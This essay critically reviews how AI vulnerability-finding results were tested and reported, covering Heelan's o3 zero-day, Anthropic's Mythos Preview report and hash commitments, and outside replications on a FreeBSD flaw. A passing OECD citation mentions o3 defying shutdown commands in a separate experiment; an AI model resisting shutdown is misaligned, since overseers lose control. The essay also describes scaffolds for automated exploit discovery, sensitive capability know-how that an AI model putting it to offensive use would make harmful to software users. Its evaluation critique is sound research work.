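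The press coverage was less accurate still. Beebom's *OpenAI's o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* said this was the first time an AI model had discovered a flaw in such complex software. Heelan had claimed only that he knew of no earlier public discussion of a language model finding a bug of this kind, which depends on several connections acting at once. The OECD's incident entry *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2025) combined the finding with an unrelated experiment by another group. The academic paper *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) is more careful, mentioning both that o3 saw only part of the code and that Heelan told it which type of bug to look for.

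The discovery depended partly on Heelan, who knew ksmbd well enough to pick out one real bug from many reports, most of them presumably wrong. The new bug also closely resembled the benchmark bug. As a reader pointed out in the comments, both involve releasing the same object too early, so a prompt written with one in mind was likely to suit the other.

### Choices that disclosure left open

Most of these criticisms are possible because Heelan was open about how he ran the test. Readers can see that he already knew the answer when he chose the code, and that the hint about use-after-free bugs made the task easier than a search from scratch. He also disclosed that he had deleted the original code file and rebuilt it for publication, so the public version may differ slightly from the one he tested.

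Heelan's other choices are harder to check, and the largest is which bugs he left out. He had found several in ksmbd and promised a later post on how o3 did across all of them, but his list of posts, which runs to January 2026, doesn't include one. Readers have the result for one bug and can't tell whether o3 did better or worse on the rest. He had a good reason to write about this one, since it led to the zero-day, but a benchmark bug that someone writes up because the test went well is likely to make the model look better than it is.

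He also published only the final prompt. Trying five drafts on the same bug and keeping the best would inflate the score, just as choosing the best of several configurations would. He says he hardly tested the wording, which suggests that he did little of this, but he does not say how many drafts he wrote.

Heelan compares o3 with Sonnet 3.7 but doesn't say whether Sonnet 3.7's thinking mode was on. In the Hacker News discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, one reader guessed that it was off, because the model's answers read like a running work log. If the reader is right, only o3 could reason at length before answering, and part of any difference in their results would come from the settings.

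He also does not explain how he decided that an answer had found the known bug. An answer might identify the right line but give the wrong reason, and with only eight successes, reclassifying two as failures would lower the success rate by a quarter.

### What a preregistration would have added

If Heelan had registered a plan before the first run, it could have listed every ksmbd bug he intended to test, so readers could have seen which results were missing. It could also have set a rule for choosing the code that did not depend on knowing the answer, such as following function calls until the text reached a fixed length. A scoring rule that put each run into exactly one category would have prevented the results from adding up to 102, and a sample size calculation would have shown that 100 runs were too few to separate o3 from Sonnet 3.7.

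A preregistered plan would probably have made little difference to the number of attempts. Heelan used the same round number for every model and reported all the failures, so there is no sign that he stopped when the results happened to be favorable. If he had registered the 100 runs in advance, readers could have checked this instead of relying on a reasonable guess.

Preregistration would have added almost nothing to the evidence for the zero-day. Nobody can specify an unknown bug in advance, and the evidence that this one is real comes from the code and the developers' fix. A registered plan would only have shown that the discovery was exploratory, a by-product of a test designed to measure something else. It also wouldn't have supplied the missing outputs or the false positives for the Claude models, unless Heelan had promised to publish them and someone had held him to it.

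Preregistration would also have had drawbacks. Heelan was working on ksmbd as a break from building tools with language models, and tried o3 on it because he "couldn't resist". He might not have bothered if he had needed to write a formal plan first. A public plan that named an unpatched kernel bug would also have helped attackers, so he would have had to keep it private until the developers released a fix.

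Heelan disclosed more in his next large test but again did not announce a plan in advance. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes asking agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write working attacks on a small JavaScript interpreter. Heelan set a limit of 30 million tokens per run, made ten runs per agent, and published the code and raw data. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. But GPT-5.2 used 50 million tokens on the hardest task, so Heelan must have raised the limit for it, and the post does not mention whether he also raised it for Opus 4.5. If he had preregistered the limit, he would have been required to explain the change.

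In the same post, he asks AI companies to test their models on difficult, real software and to publish how many tokens the models used and how many working attacks they produced, even if they produced none.

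## Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview report: what it disclosed and withheld

In April 2026, Anthropic published part of what Heelan had asked AI companies for. Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that Anthropic gave access only to selected partners and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described how the model was tested and gave run counts and costs for several tests. It disclosed much less about failures, and it could not describe most of the bugs because they had not been fixed yet. Few readers could use the model, so most had to take these results on trust.

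### The scaffold and the cost of a search

Carlini and colleagues used the same simple scaffold for all the zero-days they describe. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, then had Claude rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that processes data from the internet might get a 5. They started a separate agent on each file, in order from highest to lowest rating, with a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. Each agent read the code, ran the program to check suspected bugs, and ended with either a bug report and a demonstration or a statement that it had found nothing. A final agent read each report and decided whether the bug was "real and interesting".

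The best-known result is a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

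Quoting only the $50 would have understated the cost of the search by a factor of about 400. But the full $20,000 overstates the cost of finding that one bug, because it also paid for the other findings. If there were 40 of them, the average cost was about $500 each, but Carlini and colleagues don't say how many were serious.

The 1,000 runs also don't give a success rate for the headline bug, because each agent focused on its own file and most of those files didn't contain the bug. To estimate how reliably Mythos Preview finds it, readers would need to know how many agents examined the right file and how many of those found the bug.

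| Test | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | About 1,000, for under $20,000 | The headline bug and several dozen other findings |
| FFmpeg, a video library | Several hundred, for about $10,000 | A 16-year-old bug and several others |
| OSS-Fuzz programs | One at each of roughly 7,000 entry points | 595 less serious crashes, full control of 10 programs |
| Known Firefox flaws | Not given | 181 working exploits |
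| Known Linux flaws | 40 flaws, chosen by the model from 100 | Working exploits for more than half |
| New Linux flaws, attacked remotely | Several thousand scans | No working exploit |

The OSS-Fuzz test gives the firmest comparison between models, because Anthropic gave each model one run at every entry point and graded the worst crash. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten programs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained control of none. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally good, there would be only about a 0.2% chance that all ten successes came from the same model. Mythos Preview still succeeded in only about one run in 700.

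The Firefox result is harder to interpret because Carlini and colleagues don't give Mythos Preview's number of attempts. The model produced working exploits 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times, while Opus 4.6 had produced them twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview's success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to over 80%, depending on what "several hundred" means and whether both models had the same number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues disclose in a footnote that the test left out the browser's process sandbox and other defences.

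In the test on 100 known Linux flaws, Mythos Preview itself picked the 40 that looked exploitable. It succeeded on more than half of those, which could be as little as 21% of the original 100. Carlini and colleagues disclosed both totals, so readers can calculate the success rate from either.

### The check on 198 reports

Anthropic hired security contractors to check bug reports before sending them to maintainers. The contractors gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of the 198 reports they had reviewed, and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues concluded that, if this agreement held for the remaining findings, they would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

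With 198 reports, sampling error alone means the exact-agreement rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 93%. A bigger problem is that the 198 may not resemble the rest, because Anthropic sent the most severe bugs to the contractors first. Agreement on severity also doesn't measure the share of reports that describe a real bug, which Carlini and colleagues didn't give.

Anthropic (2026) later published a fuller comparison on its vulnerability dashboard. By 2 November, outside firms had rated 1,868 of the findings listed there and agreed exactly with Claude on 88.0%, almost the same as in April. But they agreed on only 170 of the 302 findings that Claude had rated critical (56%), and these ratings matter most. The overall figure is higher because Claude had rated most of the sample high, and the firms agreed on 96% of those findings.

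Including the findings they had upgraded, the firms rated 189 as critical, 37% fewer than Claude did. If the April estimate of a thousand critical vulnerabilities relied on Claude's ratings, the actual number was probably lower by a similar proportion.

### What the April report left out

Carlini and colleagues describe one scaffold, which Anthropic had already used in earlier searches. They don't say whether they also tried other prompts, ranking methods or filters with Mythos Preview, or whether they capped the tokens or time for each run. If they used only that scaffold, their results aren't inflated by picking the best of several setups, but readers can't confirm that they did. Readers also can't tell whether the team planned 1,000 runs on OpenBSD in advance or stopped there because they were happy with the results.

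The report does not list or count the projects in which the model found nothing. Carlini and colleagues write that it found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, so it probably had few complete failures among the biggest targets. They don't indicate how often it failed on smaller projects. Anthropic's dashboard, which opened in May, did not add this information. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied its first figures to a security mailing list: 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities across 281 projects. To work out how often a search succeeds, readers would also need the number of projects searched.

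The report also omits the number of false positives before filtering. The final agent discarded minor bugs as well as false ones, and Carlini and colleagues don't say how many bug reports it rejected. This omission matters little for memory errors, which a crash detector can confirm. They found no false positives in FFmpeg, and all 112 bugs they had earlier found with Opus 4.6 and sent to Firefox's developers were real. They acknowledge that they have no equally reliable check for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, but they give no error rate for those.

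Carlini and colleagues are open about choosing examples to impress. They call the first three zero-days they describe "particularly interesting", and they chose two of the Linux exploits because they best demonstrated the model's abilities. They also write that the exploits they can discuss are the simplest ones, a claim that no outsider could check at the time.

### Why unpatched bugs limit disclosure

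More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched in April. A detailed report on any of them could have helped attackers, so Anthropic withheld the details until maintainers had time to respond. Heelan had the same problem, but with one or two bugs rather than thousands.

Patching and human review have both been slow. The Decoder reported that maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities by 22 May. On 2 November, Anthropic counted 629 patches for 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities, or 12%. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had produced over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months and that people had been able to review only about 6,000.

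The danger to users justifies withholding what and where a bug is, but not the number of runs, projects searched, prompts tried or reports rejected, since none of these totals would help an attacker find a flaw. Naming the projects in which the model found nothing would carry some risk, because attackers could infer that other well-known projects had bugs. Publishing only the number of projects without findings would avoid this.

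### How hash commitments work

Carlini and colleagues recognised that readers could not verify claims about secret bugs, so they published 15 hash commitments. Each works as follows:

1. Anthropic writes a document, such as a bug report, and keeps it secret.
2. It runs the document through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. The function used in April, SHA-3-224, produces a code of 224 bits, written as 56 characters.
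3. It publishes the code, called a hash.
4. Once the bug is fixed or the disclosure deadline arrives, it publishes the document.
5. Anyone can run the document through the same function and check that the result matches the published hash.

Changing even one comma in the document would produce a completely different hash. Readers can't work out the document from its hash, and Anthropic can't swap in another document later. Carlini and colleagues attribute both protections to preimage resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find a document that produces a given hash. Strictly, preventing a swap also requires collision resistance, because someone could prepare two documents with the same hash in advance. Finding such a pair would take about 2^112 tries, far beyond the capacity of any computer.

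A short or predictable document needs a long random string added before hashing, so that nobody can work out its contents by guessing. Without the string, if an evaluator sealed only the number of runs it planned to make, anyone could hash every number up to a million and see which one matched.

If Anthropic releases a document that matches a hash it published earlier, the match proves that it had that exact document when it published the hash. Until then, the hash proves almost nothing, and Carlini and colleagues themselves note that the files "could be empty". Even a released document covers only a successful result, and doesn't show how many runs failed, how much they cost or how many false reports came with them.

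### Which commitments Anthropic has opened

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to its document within 135 days of reporting the bug. For bugs reported by 7 April, when they published the hashes, the deadline was 20 August at the latest. A copy of their report from 17 July still showed all 15 hashes, which suggests Anthropic had not replaced any by then. It is unclear how many it has replaced since.

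Some bugs that Anthropic has since made public resemble the sealed ones. The dashboard lists a flaw in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines, and one in the cryptography library Botan. Both fit descriptions in the April report. Two more possible matches, an Android lock-screen bypass and a way to crash Windows servers remotely, appear in Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October.

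A resemblance doesn't confirm a match, however, because readers need the original document to check the hash. Anthropic credits the October results to an unreleased model that it had used "over the past few months", but Microsoft had patched the Windows bug in April. If one of the April hashes matched a document about this bug, readers would know that Anthropic had already found the bug when it announced Mythos Preview.

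### A larger ledger of sealed findings

The dashboard's disclosure ledger is a much larger set of commitments, with 7,349 entries on 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each entry is a SHA-3-512 hash of a file containing the project, the bug's location and description, the severity ratings and the steps to reproduce it. The April commitments used a different hash function, so opening a ledger entry doesn't by itself open an April commitment.

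Anthropic promises never to remove a hash from the ledger and marks any that it withdraws. This helps prevent selective opening, in which an evaluator seals a hundred claims and opens only those that turned out to be true. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reported 419 withdrawn entries and 1,654 duplicates on 2 November. Anthropic also disclosed that three of its November totals were lower than in October, mainly because it had found many duplicates.

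The dates are less reliable, because Anthropic takes each entry's commitment date from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than when the company computed or first listed the hash. Proving a date therefore requires a copy of the ledger that someone other than Anthropic saved at the time.

Anthropic was also slow to open entries at first. About three weeks after the launch, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found ten entries still sealed past the company's 90-day limit. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also noticed that the ledger omitted a FreeBSD flaw featured in the April report, though the dashboard listed it by November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical vulnerabilities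 in January 2027, which should let readers check those entries sooner.

The dashboard gives an error rate, which was missing in April. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November and judged 367 (5.8%) invalid. Anthropic counts a real bug as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers won't fix it. The firms prioritized findings of critical and high severity, so the 31,590 unreviewed candidates may contain a larger share of false positives.

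Maintainers have begun to provide independent evidence on this. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes 372 reports from Anthropic's scanning service about radare2, a tool for analysing programs. The maintainer could test every report and found no false positives, which puts the false-positive rate for similar reports on that project below about 1%. The reports came with crash logs, so the result may not apply to logic flaws. The maintainer also gave much of the credit to Anthropic's private scaffold, the software around the model, which suggests that readers need to know more about it.

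### Sealing a test plan

An evaluator could use the same method to preregister a test without naming its targets. Before the first run, it would write down the targets, the scaffold, the number of runs per target, the token budget, the stopping rule and the scoring rule, add a random string, and publish a hash of the document. If it wrote a separate document for each target, it could reveal each plan once maintainers had fixed that target's bugs.

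If Anthropic had done this for OpenBSD, readers could later have checked whether it had planned 1,000 runs from the start. Anthropic could also have sealed a complete log of the runs when they ended, so that readers could count the failures once the log was safe to open.

A sealed plan, like any time-stamped plan, can't prove that testing hadn't already begun. An evaluator could also seal several plans and open only the one that best fit the results. Depositing every hash with an outside registry would show that the unopened plans existed, but it wouldn't show whether testing had started before the plans were sealed.

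### Anthropic's later reports

Anthropic disclosed much more about its test settings a month and a half later, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026). The paper tested Mythos Preview on three benchmarks made from already public vulnerabilities. Using public vulnerabilities removed the main reason for secrecy but made it more likely that a model had seen the answers. Two of the benchmarks also tested a narrower skill, writing an exploit when given a known flaw.

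The first benchmark, ExploitBench, contains 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Every model used the same scaffold and had up to 300 turns. Each model attempted each flaw three times under ordinary instructions and three more times with prompts to use the whole budget. Anthropic ran its own models but gave all the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them.

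Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 of the 41 flaws in at least one of six runs per flaw. The number of fully successful runs could therefore be anywhere from 21 to 126 out of 246. Cheng and colleagues also report an average over all runs, but it measures progress through 16 intermediate skills, not how often runs fully succeeded.

On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws, each model had two hours and its developer's recommended scaffold, with some security defences turned off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and succeeded in 226 when other flaws also counted. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 15 and 36. Reporting both counts lets readers apply either scoring rule.

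The third benchmark has only 12 tasks, in which a model must find a flaw in a financial program and steal simulated money. Each model had eight attempts per task. Mythos Preview stole $35 million over its best attempts, about 75% more than the next model, and a few valuable targets accounted for much of the gap. Anthropic released the scaffold and tasks, so others can rerun this test.

In October, Anthropic described five attacks in detail, but only after vendors had fixed the bugs. Readers could therefore check the patches, and Apple and Google credited Anthropic for some of them. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026), the company wrote that the work needed "little human involvement" but did not break down what people did at each step. It also didn't name the model, so outsiders can't tell which configuration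 produced the results. In the April report, Anthropic was clearer about human involvement, specifying that the FreeBSD attack needed no help after the first request and that researchers had worked with the model to make some browser attacks more severe.

One of the October attacks took control of a Linux server over the network, which Mythos Preview had failed to do after several thousand scans. The October result came from a different model, so it doesn't contradict the April failure, but it shows that a reported failure can quickly become outdated as evidence of what AI can do.

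In December, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic flaws and reported that the simplest methods worked best. It disclosed the more complicated methods that did worse, whereas the April report lacked this kind of information about scaffold variants.

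## Outside attempts to repeat the Mythos findings with other models

Few outsiders could use Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so outside teams tested whether cheaper or publicly available models could find the same bugs. Several teams tested models on a 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had featured in its announcement. FreeBSD's developers had already released a fix, so the testers knew where the flaw was. Success rates on this one bug still ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the model, how much code it received and how the testers scored its answers.

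The flaw is simple. One function copies a login credential of up to 400 bytes into a space with room for 96, without checking the length. The fix adds that check.

Nobody reran Mythos Preview or Anthropic's scaffold, so these tests were not reproductions and can't confirm or refute Anthropic's account of what its model did. They can only help to show whether other models had the same ability, which is relevant to Anthropic's decision to restrict access.

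### One function, with and without its fix

Stanislav Fort ran the first test within days and reported it in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He is the founder of AISLE, whose AI system finds and repairs vulnerabilities, so the company gains if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model. Fort gave eight models only the function that contains the flaw. He told them that the function handles credentials from the network and that the length comes from the incoming data, then asked them to look for vulnerabilities. Each model had one try and no tools. All eight flagged the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download.

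A model that called every function vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. Chase Brower, a reader, gave GPT-OSS-20b the fixed function and reported on X that the model still flagged it as vulnerable. Fort called this a fair test, and on 9 April published results for both versions of the function, with three runs per model on each version. The six models with complete results flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs and the fixed version in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Four of the six flagged the fixed version in most or all of their runs, often on the grounds that a negative length could get past the check, although the variable can't hold a negative number.

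The second set of results shows how little a flag from these models meant. Suppose that a share b of the functions in a project contain a bug. If a model flags a share s of those and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of its reports that are real is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

In Fort's repeat, the true positive rate (s) was 100% and the false positive rate (f) was 67%. At those rates, if one function in a hundred had a bug, only 1.5% of the flagged functions would have one, compared with 1% of functions picked at random.

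A fixed function is harder to judge than most harmless code because it differs from the vulnerable one by a single check. The false-positive rate in a real search could therefore be lower than in a test on fixed functions. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues measured this difference for a small model that scores each function, in *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026). Given one vulnerable and one harmless function, the model would score the vulnerable one higher 73% of the time. When the harmless functions were fixed versions of vulnerable ones, that fell to 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Testers learn most by using both kinds of control. Ordinary harmless code shows how many false reports to expect, and a fixed function shows whether the model has understood the flaw.

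### From one function to a directory

Fort next removed the hand-picked function from the setup. *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a free scanner that reads every file in a directory. For each file, a model first writes a briefing on details such as where outside data enters. It then searches the file for bugs, using the briefing and some worked examples. Finally, it reviews each suspected bug over several rounds, using a text search of the whole project, and an arbiter model makes the final decision. The scanner never runs the program it is checking.

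The main test used the same FreeBSD flaw, but the models now received the whole 1,653-line file, and Fort included the fixed version from the start. Six models were each run three times on each version. They reported the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the vulnerable file and in 1 of 18 runs on the fixed one.

Three of these models were also in the earlier test. Their detections fell from 9 out of 9 to 6 out of 9, and their false positives on the fixed code fell from 4 out of 9 to 1 out of 9. The scanner seems to have traded some detections for fewer false positives, although nine runs are too few to measure either change well.

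If one file in a hundred had a bug, about 12% of the reports would now be real, according to the formula above. Even that is probably too high, because Fort counted only false reports of this particular flaw in the fixed file, not other false reports on the same file.

Fort also tested the scanner on one of 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had found earlier. He discloses that he chose the one the scanner detected most reliably, and that the models missed some of the others completely. The results therefore don't show how well the scanner would detect a typical one.

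Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of reports passed the review stage, and AISLE checked the top 30 to 40 by hand with the help of coding assistants. Some were real bugs, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer quickly confirmed. Fort also reported a possible memory flaw, about 26 years old, to FreeBSD's security team. These results are better evidence than finding the Mythos bug again, because nobody knew beforehand what the scanner should find.

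All of this work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100. Fort contrasts the cheap model's price with the tens of thousands of dollars that Anthropic had quoted, but Anthropic's figures were for searches of whole projects. The kernel scan is a fairer comparison, but Fort does not say how many of the 30 to 40 reports were real, so readers cannot complete it.

### Two misses and many false positives

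In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, an independent researcher who teaches courses on such tools, then tested AISLE's published scanner on the same FreeBSD bug, but had it search a directory of about 50 files and 20,000 lines of code that contained the bug. The test used two downloadable models, GPT-OSS-20b and Google's Gemma 4 31B.

Both runs missed the FreeBSD flaw. Gemma flagged 157 possible bugs and accepted 30, but had dismissed the flaw during the search because it relied on a length check that the code doesn't contain. GPT-OSS-20b flagged 173 possible bugs, accepted 21 and left 47 undecided. The flaw was among the undecided ones because only one of three review rounds rated it valid.

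The researcher, clearbluejar, then repeated the step at which each model had failed. Gemma found the bug in all 17 new searches of the vulnerable file, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14 new reviews. Without these repeats, the researcher would have reported that neither model could find the bug.

These figures don't give a success rate for the whole scan. To report the flaw, a model must notice it in the search and then keep it in the review, so

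P(reported) = P(noticed) × P(kept, if noticed).

The new runs estimate the first probability for Gemma and the second for GPT-OSS-20b. The samples are also small, with 95% intervals of 80% to 100% for Gemma's search and 49% to 95% for GPT-OSS-20b's review.

The new searches also covered a single file, while the original miss came during a scan of the whole directory. If that difference had no effect, there was about a 6% chance that the only miss in 18 searches would be the first. The original miss may have been bad luck, as clearbluejar concludes, but repeating the full scan would have been a better check.

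False positives were a more persistent problem. clearbluejar read all 30 bug reports that Gemma had accepted and found one real defect, which was not the FreeBSD flaw. The 21 that GPT-OSS-20b had accepted were similarly poor. An extra step that asked the model whether an attacker could reach each suspected bug cut the 30 to 5 and the 21 to 4. When clearbluejar separately gave this filter a correct report of the FreeBSD flaw, it kept the report all five times.

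The filter needs testing on new code, because the researcher added it after reading the results it was meant to improve. clearbluejar doesn't say whether the one real defect passed the filter. That defect could make the program freeze, and a filter that looks for attacks might reasonably reject it. All the runs together cost about $12, so repeating the whole scan ten times would have been affordable.

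Later summaries can omit these details. De Wachter and colleagues, apparently describing this test, write that the models found the target bug but "drowned it in false positives". In the full scans, however, the target was never on the list of accepted bugs.

### Different results from the same file

Other teams tested the same FreeBSD file with their own tools. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the flaw in all three runs. Vidoc, which sells a security product, used an open-source coding agent. The model first divided the file into chunks (42 in the published example), and a separate agent examined each one.

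Vidoc tried five of Anthropic's public examples. Both models also found a flaw in the cryptography library Botan every time. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully identified the flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL. Five of the ten combinations of model and bug were therefore complete successes, fewer than the title suggests. Vidoc tested no fixed code and did not count false positives, although each of the 42 agents could have produced some.

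*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Semgrep gave five models the whole FreeBSD file and asked them to find the vulnerability, running each model eight times. Only GPT-5.4 gave the right function as its main finding, in two of its eight runs. Opus 4.6 identified the function in seven runs, but only after reporting something else. When given just the function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the nature of the flaw every time.

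For full marks, Semgrep required a model to put the right function first and give either the size of the overflow or the limit that determines it. No model did this in any of the 80 runs, even when it received only the function. If Semgrep had accepted the right function anywhere in the answer, Opus 4.6 would have had seven successes out of eight when given the whole file, instead of none.

Scoring may explain part of the difference between Semgrep's and Vidoc's results for Opus 4.6. Much of the rest probably comes from how Vidoc split the file into chunks, which gave each agent a task close to Semgrep's easier test. Vidoc's published transcript shows that the model's own plan listed the vulnerable function first among the areas to check. A model can therefore narrow down where to look in a file without help from someone who knows where the vulnerability is, but Vidoc still chose the file.

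The most carefully controlled test came from University College London in May. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, giving them the affected files but no hints. Every model had the same prompt, tools and budget, with three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts, the model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 found it once, and Kimi K2 never found it. Across all six flaws, the models succeeded in 6 of 54 attempts.

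Kimi K2 had recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time when Fort supplied only the function, which again suggests that narrowing down the code is much of the work. The Claude result is harder to interpret because David and Gervais call the model Claude Opus 4.7 but give its identifier in their methods as "claude-opus-4-20250514", dated almost a year before Mythos Preview. If the identifier is right, the test compared GPT-5.5 with a much older Claude model.

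The models David and Gervais tested submitted 53 suspected bugs. Six were successes, and one more matched a different flaw in the set of six. David and Gervais don't establish how many of the other 46 were real, and they recommend that future tests include code without the bug.

### What a claim of replication needs to specify

Many readers took Fort's first test as a replication. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, for example, states that AISLE was able to "replicate many of Anthropic's published anecdotes" with smaller, cheaper models. The test covered two of the anecdotes, with the relevant code already isolated. Only one of eight models fully explained the second, the OpenBSD flaw, even though the prompt hinted at the kind of arithmetic involved.

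Critics argue that isolating the vulnerable code removes the hardest part of finding a bug. Semgrep compares it to pulling the needle out of the haystack before asking someone to find it. Mythos Preview had to search a large codebase in which almost every function was harmless, without knowing what kind of flaw to expect. Finding a known bug also gives little indication of how many false reports someone would have had to read to reach it.

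Fort accepts that the first test gives an upper limit on what these models could do alone. He answers that a good scaffold narrows down the code automatically, and that Anthropic's own scaffold did this by ranking files. The kernel scan and Vidoc's chunks support this. But Fort's defence changes the claim from "small models can find this bug" to "a system built on small models can find it at an acceptable cost". To test the second claim, someone has to run the whole system on a whole project and count the false positives.

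Fort later used different evidence in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, citing public security advisories that credit AISLE with finding real vulnerabilities. These credits come from outsiders and show that AISLE's system works. They don't show that small models are enough, since AISLE had used a range of models, including Anthropic's. The advisories also don't include the number of failed searches.

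The tests of the FreeBSD flaw differ as follows:

| Test | Code supplied | Runs that reported the flaw | Control with the fix | False positives elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | One function | 8 of 8 | None at first, then flagged in 12 of 18 runs | Not applicable |
| Fort, scanner | One file | 13 of 18 | Flagged in 1 of 18 runs | Not counted |
| clearbluejar, full scans | About 50 files | 0 of 2 | Separate small test | 29 of 30 in one scan |
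| Vidoc Security | One file, in chunks | 6 of 6 | None | Not counted |
| Semgrep, whole file | One file | 2 of 40 as the main finding | None | Not counted |
| David and Gervais | Two files | 4 of 9 | None | Not established |

A claim to have replicated the finding could refer to any of these rows, so it should specify how much code the model received and what hints came with it. It also needs a control without the bug, because the result in the first row looks perfect until the models are tested on the fixed function too. The number of runs matters because clearbluejar's models had two misses, but repeated runs of the failed steps had high success rates. A count of false positives shows whether the output is usable.

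Running the program can remove many false positives. On the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, Niels Provos describes repeating the OpenBSD finding with public Claude models. Provos had added the faulty code himself in 1998. His automated workflow identified the flaw by reading the code but could not demonstrate it. He then guided Opus 4.6 until it crashed a real copy of the system. The crash proves that the flaw is real, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would have found and confirmed it alone, because Provos knew the answer and steered the model.

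### The scan of curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Anthropic's partners offered him access to Mythos Preview, but he never received it, and someone else ran the scan and sent him a report. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others were false positives, and one was an ordinary bug.

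The report also described about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. But he concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing", because he saw no evidence that it found more or better problems than earlier tools.

The scan was a useful test because the people who judged the results knew the code and had no product to sell. It was not a fair comparison between tools, because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and Mythos Preview was searching for whatever they had missed. Stenberg acknowledges this and notes that curl is only one project. A fair comparison would require running all the tools on the same version of curl from before those fixes.

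According to the scan's methodology note, the model checked each suspected bug by rereading the source code, whereas the agents in Anthropic's April searches ran the program. Stenberg doesn't give the number of runs or the budget.

Curl still had vulnerabilities to find after the Mythos Preview scan, which had reported only a few. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18, a record for curl, after a community effort that followed the scan. One had been in the code for 25 years, so it was present during the scan. The blog page *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* lists nine more security fixes in the following release and announces another 22 for October, including one of high severity. Some of these flaws may have been introduced after the scan.

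### Epoch AI's verdict

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It reached different conclusions about the model's ability to find vulnerabilities and its ability to exploit them.

Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a clear advance in exploitation. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI disclosed its adjustments, such as treating 65% as a perfect score on ExploitGym because attackers could not fully exploit some of the vulnerabilities it contains.

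Some people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that some of the test results came from an earlier version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. The earlier version was close to GPT-5.5. Reporting the exact version with each result would have prevented much of the disagreement.

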